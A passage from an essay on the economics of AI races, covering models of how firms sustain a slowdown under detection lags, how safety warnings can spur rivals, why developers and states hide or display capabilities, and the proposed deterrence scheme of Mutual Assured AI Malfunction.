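Unlike a firm that cheats in the secret sprint, a firm that has stopped wants its rival to notice as soon as possible. Until the rival does, the firm that stopped earns less and less and is still exposed to disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh let the news arrive after a random delay. They keep the same profits, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, but make the hazard constant and higher than α, so that with perfect monitoring both firms would stop at once. Racing for ever then becomes an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

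(λ − α + β) / (rα).

With a hazard of 1 and r = 0.1, this is 15 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6 it is 7, so here too detection must be faster when the danger is lower. If the race never ends, disaster is certain eventually. At such delays there are also equilibria in which the firms stop, but nothing guarantees that the firms will reach one.

The limit is as high as 15, even though disaster would strike after one unit on average, because these firms are very patient. A firm values a safe future at 10 times its current profit and an endless race at only 1.2 times, so even a slim chance that its rival finds out in time is worth taking. If the firms were less patient, with r = 1, the limit would fall to 1.5.

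If each firm learns quickly enough what the other has done, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would prefer the other to stop first. While they hold out, the frontier moves past the point where they would have stopped under perfect monitoring. The expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average detection delay, because a firm that stops second gains only the profit it can earn before it learns that the other has stopped. When the delay is short, that profit is small, and few firms would risk disaster for long to earn it.

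### A rival that might never stop

In the model so far, each firm knows that the other will stop once stopping is in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm may be a type that never stops. They call this type "crazy", but a confident actor would behave the same way. Here, a *reasonable* firm is one that would stop under the right conditions, and p is the probability each firm assigns to its rival being reasonable.

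With a hazard of 1, r = 0.1 and an average delay of 2, the equilibria depend on the level of trust, p. If p is below 8.7%, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both are reasonable. Between 8.7% and 17.4%, two reasonable firms may stop together at once or may never stop. Above 17.4%, stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and a firm has reason to stop first if it thinks its rival is likely to keep racing. This limits the chance that mistrust keeps two reasonable firms racing for ever. If p is 50%, that chance is at most 4.4%.

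Faster detection can do harm at first. Suppose two firms have agreed to stop on a certain date. Each could instead carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped. The table compares the options for a firm that thinks its rival is only 8.3% likely to be reasonable. In the first two columns, a reasonable rival stops on the agreed date, while in the third it stops only after learning that the firm has stopped.

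| Average delay | Stop on the date | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

An agreed stopping date works if the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3. At 2.5, for example, keeping to the date is slightly better for a firm than waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Stopping first is worth the risk if the average delay is shorter than about 0.56, because a reasonable rival will then follow quickly enough. Between these two thresholds, every equilibrium is a race to ruin. At a delay of 1, waiting is better than keeping to the date, because the proof comes sooner and the firm runs less risk in the meantime. But if both firms wait, neither ever stops and the proof never comes.

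The recovery is only partial. At a delay of 0.5, the limit on the chance that two reasonable firms never stop is still about 90%. With instant detection it is 30%, and the chance falls to zero only if one firm stops first and the other follows. Where monitoring is good but trust is poor, firms may therefore do better to agree on which one stops first than on a common date.

In this example, better detection does harm only if p is between about 7% and 12%. Firms that distrust each other this much would probably not be negotiating. But the range depends on how dangerous the technology is and how patient the firms are. With a hazard of 0.6 and r = 0.3, it is between 57% and 70%, a much more ordinary degree of doubt. A firm that was 60% sure of its rival would then be stuck in a race whenever the average delay was between about 1.1 and 2.9. An inspection system that cut the delay from 3 to 2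 would therefore make things worse, but one that cut it to 1 would help.

### More firms, uncertain danger and smaller disasters

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that four laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September. With four firms rather than two, each has to trust three others. If each of those three is independently 90% likely to be reasonable, the chance that all three are is 73%. The argument for an upper limit under perfect monitoring extends to any number of firms, but it relies on common knowledge that all of them are reasonable. More firms may also increase the danger, as they do in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

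Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that the firms agree on the hazard. Suppose instead that one puts it at 0.3 and the other at 0.9, with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0 as before. The first would rather race than pace, so the second will race in response. If the second were ahead and put the hazard above 1.0, it would slow down alone, but only until the first caught up.

The firms in the model also know exactly where the safety threshold is, which no real laboratory does. A laboratory could sincerely believe it was pacing while its rival believed it had gone too far. When releases come with a lag, the strategy that sustains pacing between the two cutoffs responds to any observed breach with a permanent race. A real agreement would need some way to settle disputes about where the threshold lies, or an honest mistake could end it.

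The two papers differ on what happens to the danger after firms stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, it ends. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which the danger already created remains for good. Whether firms stop then depends instead on how fast the hazard is rising relative to the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. A high but steady hazard gives firms no reason to stop, because they would face it anyway. In the earlier example, where the hazard rises at 40% and own progress raises profits at a rate of 50%, the firms would never stop, however dangerous the technology became, because they would have less and less of a future to protect. For AI, a pause is therefore worth much more if researchers can use it to make existing systems safer.

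A disaster that ends all profits also gives firms a stronger reason to slow down than most accidents do. If disasters could recur and each one permanently halved both firms' profits, a hazard of 0.9 would affect their decisions as much as a fatal hazard of 0.45. That is below the lower cutoff in the example, so they would race. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Huamani and Chan that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes. If customers punished AI companies for smaller failures as severely as they punish airlines, the companies would have more to lose by racing.

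### From companies to states

Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms in both papers, and suggest only that the results might also apply to the United States and China. A government would presumably care more than a company about its citizens' lives, which favours pacing. It may also care more about its relative power. If two states cared only about relative power, β would equal α and the lower cutoff would fall to zero. Neither state would gain from equal progress, so a joint slowdown would be better than a joint race at any level of danger. With α = β = 2 and a hazard of 0.6, the longest tolerable lag would be 0.28, compared with 0.09 for the firms. Intense rivalry can therefore make a joint slowdown easier to sustain, because the race that would follow a breach would be so wasteful for both sides. By contrast, in the models where each team chooses its safety once, greater enmity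 always means less safety.

Growth in computing power makes late detection a bigger problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm's top speed never changes, so a detection lag that is short enough at the start of a slowdown stays short enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two states that pause their capability research while their chip stocks double every six months. One state is six months behind and makes most of its progress by picking up the leader's methods. If it secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less left to learn from the leader as it got closer. If it waited a year before cheating, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. A monitoring system that took ten months to discover a breach would therefore be fast enough at first but too slow a year later, even though neither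 side had visibly advanced.

More evenly matched states have even less time to respond to cheating. A follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader and no need to learn from it, would catch up in 4.4 months if it began cheating at the start of the pause, and in 2.4 months if it began a year later. If the two states started with equal capabilities, a cheating state would be ahead immediately, and the time left to respond would depend on how large its lead had to be before it could use it. In the main example, the leader might still win the race after being overtaken. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader sat out a full 36-month pause, the follower would pass it, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. Gan's deadlines for detection therefore matter only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself,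 for instance because a state could use it before either side finished.

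## Why AI developers conceal progress

Developers largely control how long a detection lag lasts by deciding when to release a model and whether to tell anyone that it exists. Fudenberg and Koh's models leave out this choice. Secrecy can keep rivals from speeding up, but it can also leave everyone else unprepared, because a single finding often reveals both progress and danger. For example, a laboratory that warns hospitals that its model can break into their computers also tells competitors that it has built such a model.

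Ding (2026) analyses this dilemma mathematically in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. The laboratory worries about *pursuit*, a rival's decision to speed up after learning or inferring that another actor is ahead.

### A warning with two audiences

In Ding's model, a laboratory tests its own system and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its research is "advanced", meaning far enough ahead to be worth chasing but close enough to catch. If it has found a danger, it can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning proves that the danger is real but contains nothing about the laboratory's progress. Defenders respond to a warning, for example by patching software. A rival then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up.

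A warning can still suggest to the rival that the laboratory is advanced, because advanced systems are more often dangerous. In Ding's example, 20% of evaluations find a danger. A laboratory that finds one is advanced 70% of the time, compared with 10% for a laboratory that finds none. By speeding up, the rival gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. It also loses 3 either way, and another 3 if the danger is real, since a rushed project might then cause an accident that hurts the rival too. Without any news, speeding up is worth −1.4 on average, so the rival keeps to its plan. After a warning, speeding up is worthwhile if the sender is at least 60% likely to be advanced.

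Each warning gives the laboratory a return, b, which combines its own protection from accidents with any outside reward. Preparing a warning takes work, such as independent validation and removing details that would help attackers, and this lowers the laboratory's payoff by an amount between 0 and 12, with every amount equally likely. Pursuit lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 3 and any other laboratory's by 1, because the advanced one has a valuable lead to lose.

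### Why the leaders stay silent more often

Let b be 4, and suppose the rival ignored all warnings. Laboratories would publish a dangerous finding whenever doing so cost them less than 4, which would happen a third of the time. Advanced laboratories would issue 70% of those warnings, so the rival would do better to speed up. But if the rival always sped up after a warning, an advanced laboratory would publish only if its cost was below 1, and any other laboratory only if its cost was below 3. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and speeding up would not be worth the expense.

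The equilibrium lies between these extremes, with the rival speeding up after 61% of warnings. Advanced laboratories report 18% of their dangerous findings and others report 28%. At those rates, exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival is indifferent between its two options. A laboratory facing a cost of 3 would publish if it was behind and stay silent if it was ahead, even with the same evidence of danger. Its silence would reveal little, because about 84% of silent laboratories have found no danger.

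Since chief executives don't make decisions at random with a 61% probability, it is more natural to imagine many possible rivals, some with idle chips and some without, so that an outsider can't predict which will respond. Ding shows that the main results also hold in that version, although the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories is no longer exactly constant.

### Adding a confidential channel

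At b = 4, public warnings do little to reduce the risk of an accident. The defenders' response to a warning lowers that risk by 3 percentage points, but pursuit follows 61% of warnings and raises it by 4 points, so a warning lowers the risk by about 0.6 points on average. Laboratories issue warnings after only 4% of evaluations, so the average risk across all evaluations falls by just 0.024 points, from 3.6%.

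Ding then adds a confidential way for a laboratory to warn defenders without the rival finding out. It reaches fewer defenders, so a report lowers the risk by 2 points instead of 3 and is worth 3.75 to the laboratory instead of 4. An advanced laboratory that goes public gains an extra 0.25 but loses 3 if the rival pursues it. If the chance of pursuit were above 8.3%, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from laboratories that were not ahead, and the rival would have no reason to pursue them. The chance of pursuit therefore settles at 8.3%.

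Advanced laboratories now report 31% of their dangerous findings, about a third of them confidentially, and other laboratories report 33%. Accident risk falls by 0.159 points, more than six times as much as before. About four fifths of that reduction comes from public warnings, which have become more common and less likely to provoke the rival. With the confidential channel alone, the reduction would be 0.125 points.

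These results come from a model with invented numbers, so they don't measure how often real warnings lead to pursuit. Even the sixfold improvement lowers the accident risk only from 3.6% to about 3.4%. The model is more useful for showing that a confidential channel can make public warnings safer as well as replace some of them.

### How rewards for warnings can backfire

A government that wanted more warnings might pay for them or offer legal protection to laboratories that come forward. The table shows what happens in Ding's example as the outside reward rises, with only the public channel available. The reporting rates in the no-reward, second and fourth rows are new calculations from Ding's formulas.

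| Outside reward | Dangers reported by advanced laboratories | Dangers reported by others | Warnings followed by pursuit | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.7 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 (b = 4) | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 4.2 | 23% | 35% | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 (b = 7) | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

Without a reward, a laboratory warns only if the protection it gets from defenders outweighs the extra accident risk from its rival's pursuit. Since both firms face the same accident, every such warning makes the world safer on average. With a reward, the laboratory also warns in some cases where the protection does not outweigh the extra risk. A small reward still helps, because the laboratory would otherwise ignore the harm that an accident does to everyone else. As rewards grow, laboratories that are more advanced become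 willing to report. The rival then has more to gain from pursuing after a warning, so it does so more often.

An official could easily miss the problem from the published record, because until pursuit becomes certain, every warning is true and the share from advanced laboratories stays at 60%. Paying the same reward for confidential reports would solve the problem in this example, since pursuit would then stay at 8.3% whatever the size of the reward. Compulsory publication would do worse than voluntary warnings, because the rival would know that 70% of the published dangers came from advanced laboratories and would always speed up, raising the accident risk by 0.2 points.

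In *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti reach a similar conclusion about a different kind of race, in which firms compete to be first to invest in a project of uncertain value. They find that a moderate subsidy for disclosure does the most good and that promoting disclosure uniformly may backfire.

### When a visible lead discourages rivals

Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up. If it couldn't, news of the laboratory's progress would give the rival less reason to speed up, and the laboratories furthest ahead would have the most reason to disclose their progress. Ding cites two working papers from 2026 on this motive. Kocourek and Kováč examine when revealing progress leads a rival to abandon its research. Shao, Wu and Zhang study milestones that encourage rivals by showing that a problem is solvable, but also deter them by showing that the leader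 is further ahead. In their model, firms disclose when deterrence is the stronger effect.

The earlier paper *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) explains how news of a rival's breakthrough can make a firm work harder or less hard, depending on its own progress. It models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent and can adjust their effort at every moment. With a prize of 1, a discount rate of 10% and a cost of effort equal to half its square, the paper's equations imply that when firms can see each other's progress, a firm without a breakthrough works about 29% less hard if its rival has one. A firm with one breakthrough works about 48% harder if its rival also has one, because the two are then level.

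Kocourek finds that when firms can keep a breakthrough secret, whether they reveal it depends on how hard the research is. When breakthroughs take a long time, a successful firm reveals its own immediately, because its rival probably hasn't had one yet and will be discouraged by the news. When breakthroughs come quickly, no firm reveals them. When the research is of intermediate difficulty, each firm would rather the other revealed first, because it could then keep its own success secret and know more than its rival. If AI speeds up AI research, this result suggests that developers will have less reason to announce interim progress.

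Some evidence from outside AI comes from drug companies. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, found that companies were deterred from investing in research when strong rivals disclosed interim successes, but encouraged to invest when weak rivals did. Kao (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, found that the approval of a competitor's drug made a company 13% less likely to report its own trial results. Both studies suggest that real companies respond to what rivals reveal, though patents make a lead in drugs much easier to defend than a lead in AI.

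The leading American laboratories are probably close enough together that news of a rival's progress makes them work harder, but the same news might persuade a smaller company to give up. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning can also discourage firms from disclosing the advances they make along the way. If the AI market will be worth $30 trillion, developers are likely to keep a good deal of their progress secret.

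### Tools, thieves and awkward findings

A developer may also keep a model to itself because it helps build the next one. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) asks why a company would give competitors the tools that speed up its own research. Google had already trained a coding assistant on private data for its own engineers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) predicted that companies would cut back outside access for this reason, and that some of the most advanced systems might never be released.

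That forecast has been only moderately accurate so far. In October 2026, Anthropic was offering approved security professionals access to what it called "our most capable models" (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Companies that have to pay for their own computing power cannot easily stop selling their best product.

Developers also have reason to conceal progress because of the risk of theft. Delaney and Acharya argue that a spy who wants to catch up with the leaders has to steal an unreleased model, because a released one is already months old. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Keeping quiet about a model makes it a less obvious target, but is a poor substitute for securing it.

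A rival can also copy some of a released model's abilities by training its own model on the released model's answers, which is called *distillation*. According to the personal website mythos.one, Anthropic's Fable 5 automatically redirects distillation requests to an older model, along with risky questions about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic evidently found a way to limit this kind of copying without withholding the whole model.

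Companies may hold back safety research too, although in the model by Armstrong and colleagues everyone gains when companies publish it. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that the company does not publish most of its safety work. The *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind was especially wary of publishing papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs.

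The DeepMind reports are the best evidence of a competitive motive, because they come from people who worked under the policy. The essay also suggests that companies might keep a safety method secret to be "the only safe lab", or because using it would be too expensive and not using it would look bad. These motives are plausible but speculative. As the essay acknowledges, lack of time may explain most of the unpublished work, and some results are better kept private because they would help attackers or speed up capability research.

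### Avoiding the government

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected users. Lawfare reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls three days after the release to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, presumably Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

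The withdrawal gives developers a reason to keep strong models for internal use, since a company that uses a model only for its own research has no sales for the government to interrupt. But a developer may hold back a model for other reasons. Less than three months after Anthropic's models returned, OpenAI announced that it had an unreleased model much stronger than its GPT-6 Astra, which a company trying to avoid officials' attention would be unlikely to do.

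### Investors, customers and recruits

Keeping everything secret would hurt most companies. Investors want to know that a company is ahead before they pay for its next data centre, and customers choosing a supplier want to know whose models will be best next year. Researchers like to work with the strongest models and to publish what they find. Delaney and Acharya note that very strict security might put off talented people who are used to Silicon Valley's openness.

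A company would like to share good news with investors but not with rivals, who read the same announcements. It can demonstrate a capability without explaining how it works. Kocourek cites Samsung's video of a folding phone and SpaceX's rocket launches as examples. A mathematical proof found by an AI can serve the same purpose, because anyone can check it without learning how to build the AI.

Kocourek and Ding both assume that a company can prove what it discloses. Without proof, a company that needs money can exaggerate its progress. Investors and rivals who suspect this will discount its claims, but they may not discount them enough, and a false claim can then spur rivals to race just as a real lead would. Publicity also counts as an outside reward in Ding's model, so a laboratory that wins customers by issuing warnings may issue some that cause more harm by spurring rivals than they prevent,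 even if all of them are true.

### Mythos and "fear-based marketing"

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company said it lacked the safeguards to release the model safely. It instead gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom among the launch partners and reports that Anthropic gave participants $100 million in credits to use the model. Two weeks later, Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing" in a podcast interview.

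Later evidence shows that the danger was real. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. That is the company's own count, but an outside test supports the same conclusion. According to Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor's blog, the UK AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos could take over an entire simulated network. The institute added that real systems often have further protections.

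None of this refutes Altman, since a true warning can also be good marketing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model, the first time it had done so without putting the model on sale. The description showed Mythos broadly outperforming Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old. Defenders did not need all of those comparisons to repair their software, though people studying the model's safety could use them. Two months later, Anthropic was selling a model of the same class. A company would have acted this way whether it wanted to give defenders time or to build demand. Altman had his own reason to play down a competitor's achievement.

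Anthropic's stated motive is on record and fits what it did. The commercial motive is an inference, though it may also be correct. The announcement's effect on rivals is harder to establish. OpenAI widened access to its own cybersecurity programme a week later, but that programme had been running since February, and Ding observes that no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's news changed OpenAI's plans. Giving more defenders access is also different from the faster capability research that makes pursuit dangerous in the model.

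Glasswing combined Ding's two channels. Anthropic announced the danger publicly and sent details of unrepaired flaws to the affected organisations in confidence. One of them was Google, which makes some of the world's most widely used software and is also one of Anthropic's main rivals. A real confidential channel may therefore have to include a rival, whereas Ding's version works because the rival cannot see it.

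### OpenAI hears a rumour

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether the equations could predict that a smoothly moving fluid would reach infinite speed, which is physically impossible, and there was a million-dollar prize for the answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of why the company tried to solve the problem.

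On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. "Inspired by these rumors" and by the rapid improvement of a new internal model, it began trying that day to solve all those still open. After the model solved an easier problem about frictionless fluids, OpenAI moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

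The rumour about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, was at least partly wrong. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that they had solved a version of the frictionless problem on 15 August, but not Navier–Stokes itself. OpenAI had raced to match a result that its rivals did not have, and learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof.

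Economists have described a similar effect, in which one firm's success shows the others that a problem is easier than they feared. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a model by Choi in which an early success always helps the opponent in this way. A rumour of success can have the same effect, even if it is false, as long as the problem is solvable.

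Buckmaster made a more serious allegation, that OpenAI learned about the method he and Alpöge were using and then adopted it. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this, telling reporters "We did not use their prompt or models or proof", but notes that the two approaches to Navier–Stokes were similar. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that nobody accessed their data to solve the problem, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Whatever happened, people with valuable unpublished work now have a reason to keep it out of AI companies' products.

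By OpenAI's own account, a rumour of someone else's progress helped trigger a large and immediate response. It is less clear how much the rumour mattered, because OpenAI also had a powerful new model that it wanted to test. The response consisted mainly of running that model on hard mathematics, and there is no sign that the rumour led OpenAI to train it faster or take less care. The episode therefore supports the part of Ding's story in which news of progress invites pursuit better than the part in which pursuit makes an accident more likely.

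OpenAI said it published the proof to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. The proof was also very good advertising, and it appeared the morning after Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own result.

### How far ahead the internal models are

Outsiders know little about the models that companies use only internally. Delaney and Acharya wrote in 2025 that the major models typically spend months inside a company before release, partly for safety testing. That year, an OpenAI model performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the company planned to wait months before releasing it. Anthropic released a public version of Mythos about two months after announcing the preview, and the model must have existed for some time before the announcement.

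The OpenAI model that solved Navier–Stokes began training on 28 August and was working on the Millennium problems four days later. OpenAI replaced it with a further-trained version during the effort. A company can evidently use a model for frontier research long before it has a finished product, so counting the delay from the end of training would understate the gap.

A gap in months is also different from a gap in ability. OpenAI called the new model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, but a few months of extra training could improve a model slightly at everything or transform one important skill. The difference matters for pacing because even a two-month head start could exceed the longest detection lag at which firms would still slow down together.

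The known examples are unlikely to be typical. Outsiders know about Mythos because Anthropic disclosed it to recruit defenders, and about the Navier–Stokes model because OpenAI chose to show what the model could do. A developer would have much less reason to disclose a model that was mainly useful for designing its successor.

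## Why states hide or display their capabilities

Misjudging a rival's strength is more dangerous for a government than for a company, because the government may start a war or spend a fortune preparing for one that nobody intends. Long before AI, political scientists were asking why governments don't simply tell each other how strong they are.

### Bargains that both sides would prefer to war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states go to war at all. War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful deal should always leave both better off. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, fighting would cost each of them 20, and the first has a 60% chance of winning. The first state expects 40 from a war (60 minus 20) and the second expects 20 (40 minus 20). Any division that gives the first state between 40 and 80 is better for both than fighting.

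Disagreement about strength can remove this range. If each state thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each demands at least 60 of the 100 being divided, so they can't both be satisfied. With these costs, no deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 140%. Rational leaders should realise that the other side may know something they don't, and share what they know. Fearon argues that they often can't, because each also wants a good deal and so has reason to mislead the other.

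In a second example, the first state takes a share of the territory, and the second either accepts or fights. Each has an even chance of winning. War would cost the first state 10, and it thinks the cost to the second is equally likely to be 10 or 40. The second state would let it take up to 60 if that cost is 10, and up to 90 if it is 40. Taking 60 is safe, but taking 90 brings either 90 or a war worth 40, which averages 65, so the first state takes 90 and accepts a 50% risk of war. The second state could announce that war would cost it only 10, but it would say so even if the cost were 40, so the first state learns nothing from the announcement.

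In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and took little notice. Before its 1904 war with Japan, Russia refused to compromise because it was almost certain that it could win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once, partly because it had excellent intelligence on Russian forces. But Japan couldn't explain its confidence without giving away its plans, and Russia would have had no reason to believe an unsupported claim.

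Mobilising troops is a stronger signal than any announcement, but it works by creating a real danger of war, so it sometimes causes one.

Fearon's other main explanation is that a state may be unable to guarantee that it will keep a bargain once it grows stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this is the greater danger in the approach to superintelligence, because the winner might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leader that tries to signal that it would not abuse such an advantage. Its rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack before the leader has the advantage. The signal can reassure the rival only if a leader planning to dominate would be unwilling to copy it.

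### When a secret weapon is worth showing

Some military capabilities may stop working once the enemy learns about them. A state that can disable enemy missiles through a software flaw, for example, may lose that ability if the enemy finds out and repairs the flaw, whereas a new tank still works after it is revealed. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of American submarine tracking. In the 1960s the United States was very good at following Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. When a spy ring revealed it, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost.

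But a state can't deter a rival with a weapon the rival doesn't know about. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, find that two things matter most in a long peacetime competition. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if it has another to replace it, and if the rival would be slow to counter it. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States published its recordings of Soviet air-defence radio. The United States had other ways to listen, and changing the whole system would have been expensive for the Soviet military. At about the same time, the United States was allegedly developing CANOPY WING, a programme to disrupt Soviet command systems, and kept it secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily.

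A state can also reveal what a weapon does and hide how it works, as *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) recommends. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that they were effective while feeding it false technical details. According to Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure*, partial disclosure can even lead a rival to waste money on defences against a weapon it only half understands.

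### Finished weapons and unfinished projects

Under Green and Long's test, a state should hide a software flaw that its AI has found, because a single repair would make the discovery useless. A general lead in AI is harder to classify. A rival can't protect itself from a better model with a repair, but it can steal the model, sabotage the project or start a crash programme of its own. These responses take time, so whether the leader should hide or display its lead depends on how much time the rival has left.

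A state that expects a decisive strategic advantage has reason to hide its progress until it has the advantage, because an unfinished weapon may invite attack. It then has reason to display the finished weapon, to deter attack. It might show an unfinished project if its lead were so long that rivals would give up, or if it needed to impress allies. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, predicts that China or the United States might run disinformation campaigns to make its AI look worse than it is.

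A state that is behind has reason to exaggerate its capabilities, since visible weakness could encourage a rival to make harsher demands. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the American reaction to his keeping inspectors out. The bluff may have impressed Iran, but it also helped the United States justify an invasion. A government that exaggerated its progress towards superintelligence would similarly risk attracting sabotage that it had no weapon to deter.

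The missile gap shows how a bluff can intensify an arms race. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missile production hid a shortage for a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States had fallen behind in missiles. Satellite photographs then showed how few the Soviet Union had, and in October 1961 the Pentagon announced that American forces were stronger. A year later Khrushchev was putting missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for the shortage.

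Overestimation doesn't explain the whole build-up, though, because the United States built most of its missiles after learning that its estimates had been too high. Orders already placed, pressure from the armed forces and the wish to stay ahead can keep a race going after the mistake that started it has been corrected. Better information about Chinese AI might likewise do more to prevent an American crash programme than to stop one.

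### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In most of the games so far, a state whose rival was building could only build too or hold back. Sabotage gives it a third option. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the scheme *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

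*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. A threatened state would disrupt the rival's project first, starting with covert sabotage and escalating, if necessary, to open cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none should try to dominate. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on the threat of wrecking a project before it is complete. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems develops its successors without human help.

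Whether a state would really attack depends on four quantities. Let d be the chance that the rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage if nobody interferes, V the loss this would cause, s the chance that an attack prevents it, and K the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile if

d × s × V > K.

Suppose V is 100 and an attack has a 50% chance of working. The state loses 2 by attacking and has a 30% chance of losing another 40 to retaliation, so K is 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 14. The state should attack if it thinks d is above 28%.

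This calculation doesn't require the attacker to have an AI programme of its own. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with weak domestic AI, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. A state might also attack because it thought the rival would lose control of its AI, a risk that adds to the expected loss from leaving the project alone.

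### What a state would have to see

A rival deciding whether to attack must estimate d from outside. Suppose a large, closed data centre is either part of a bid for dominance with a 70% chance of success or a commercial service with a 5% chance of leading to dominance. If the rival thinks there is a one-third chance that it is part of a bid, its average estimate of d is about 27%, just under the threshold. It holds back, so a real bid would go ahead. If its suspicion rises to 40%, the average becomes 31% and it attacks, even if the data centre is only a commercial service.

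A government seeking dominance would therefore disguise its project as commercial, while one with a harmless project would want rivals to see it clearly. MAIM works only if rivals can tell the two projects apart, but it gives a government seeking dominance a strong reason to prevent that.

The AI Frontiers commentary questions whether the United States and China could tell a threatening AI project from an ordinary one in time. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm may matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. A stockpile of chips, however, might be meant for an ordinary cloud service. If progress were very fast, a state might have to choose between attacking on poor evidence and waiting until it was too late.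 Each side might then strike early because it feared that the other was about to.

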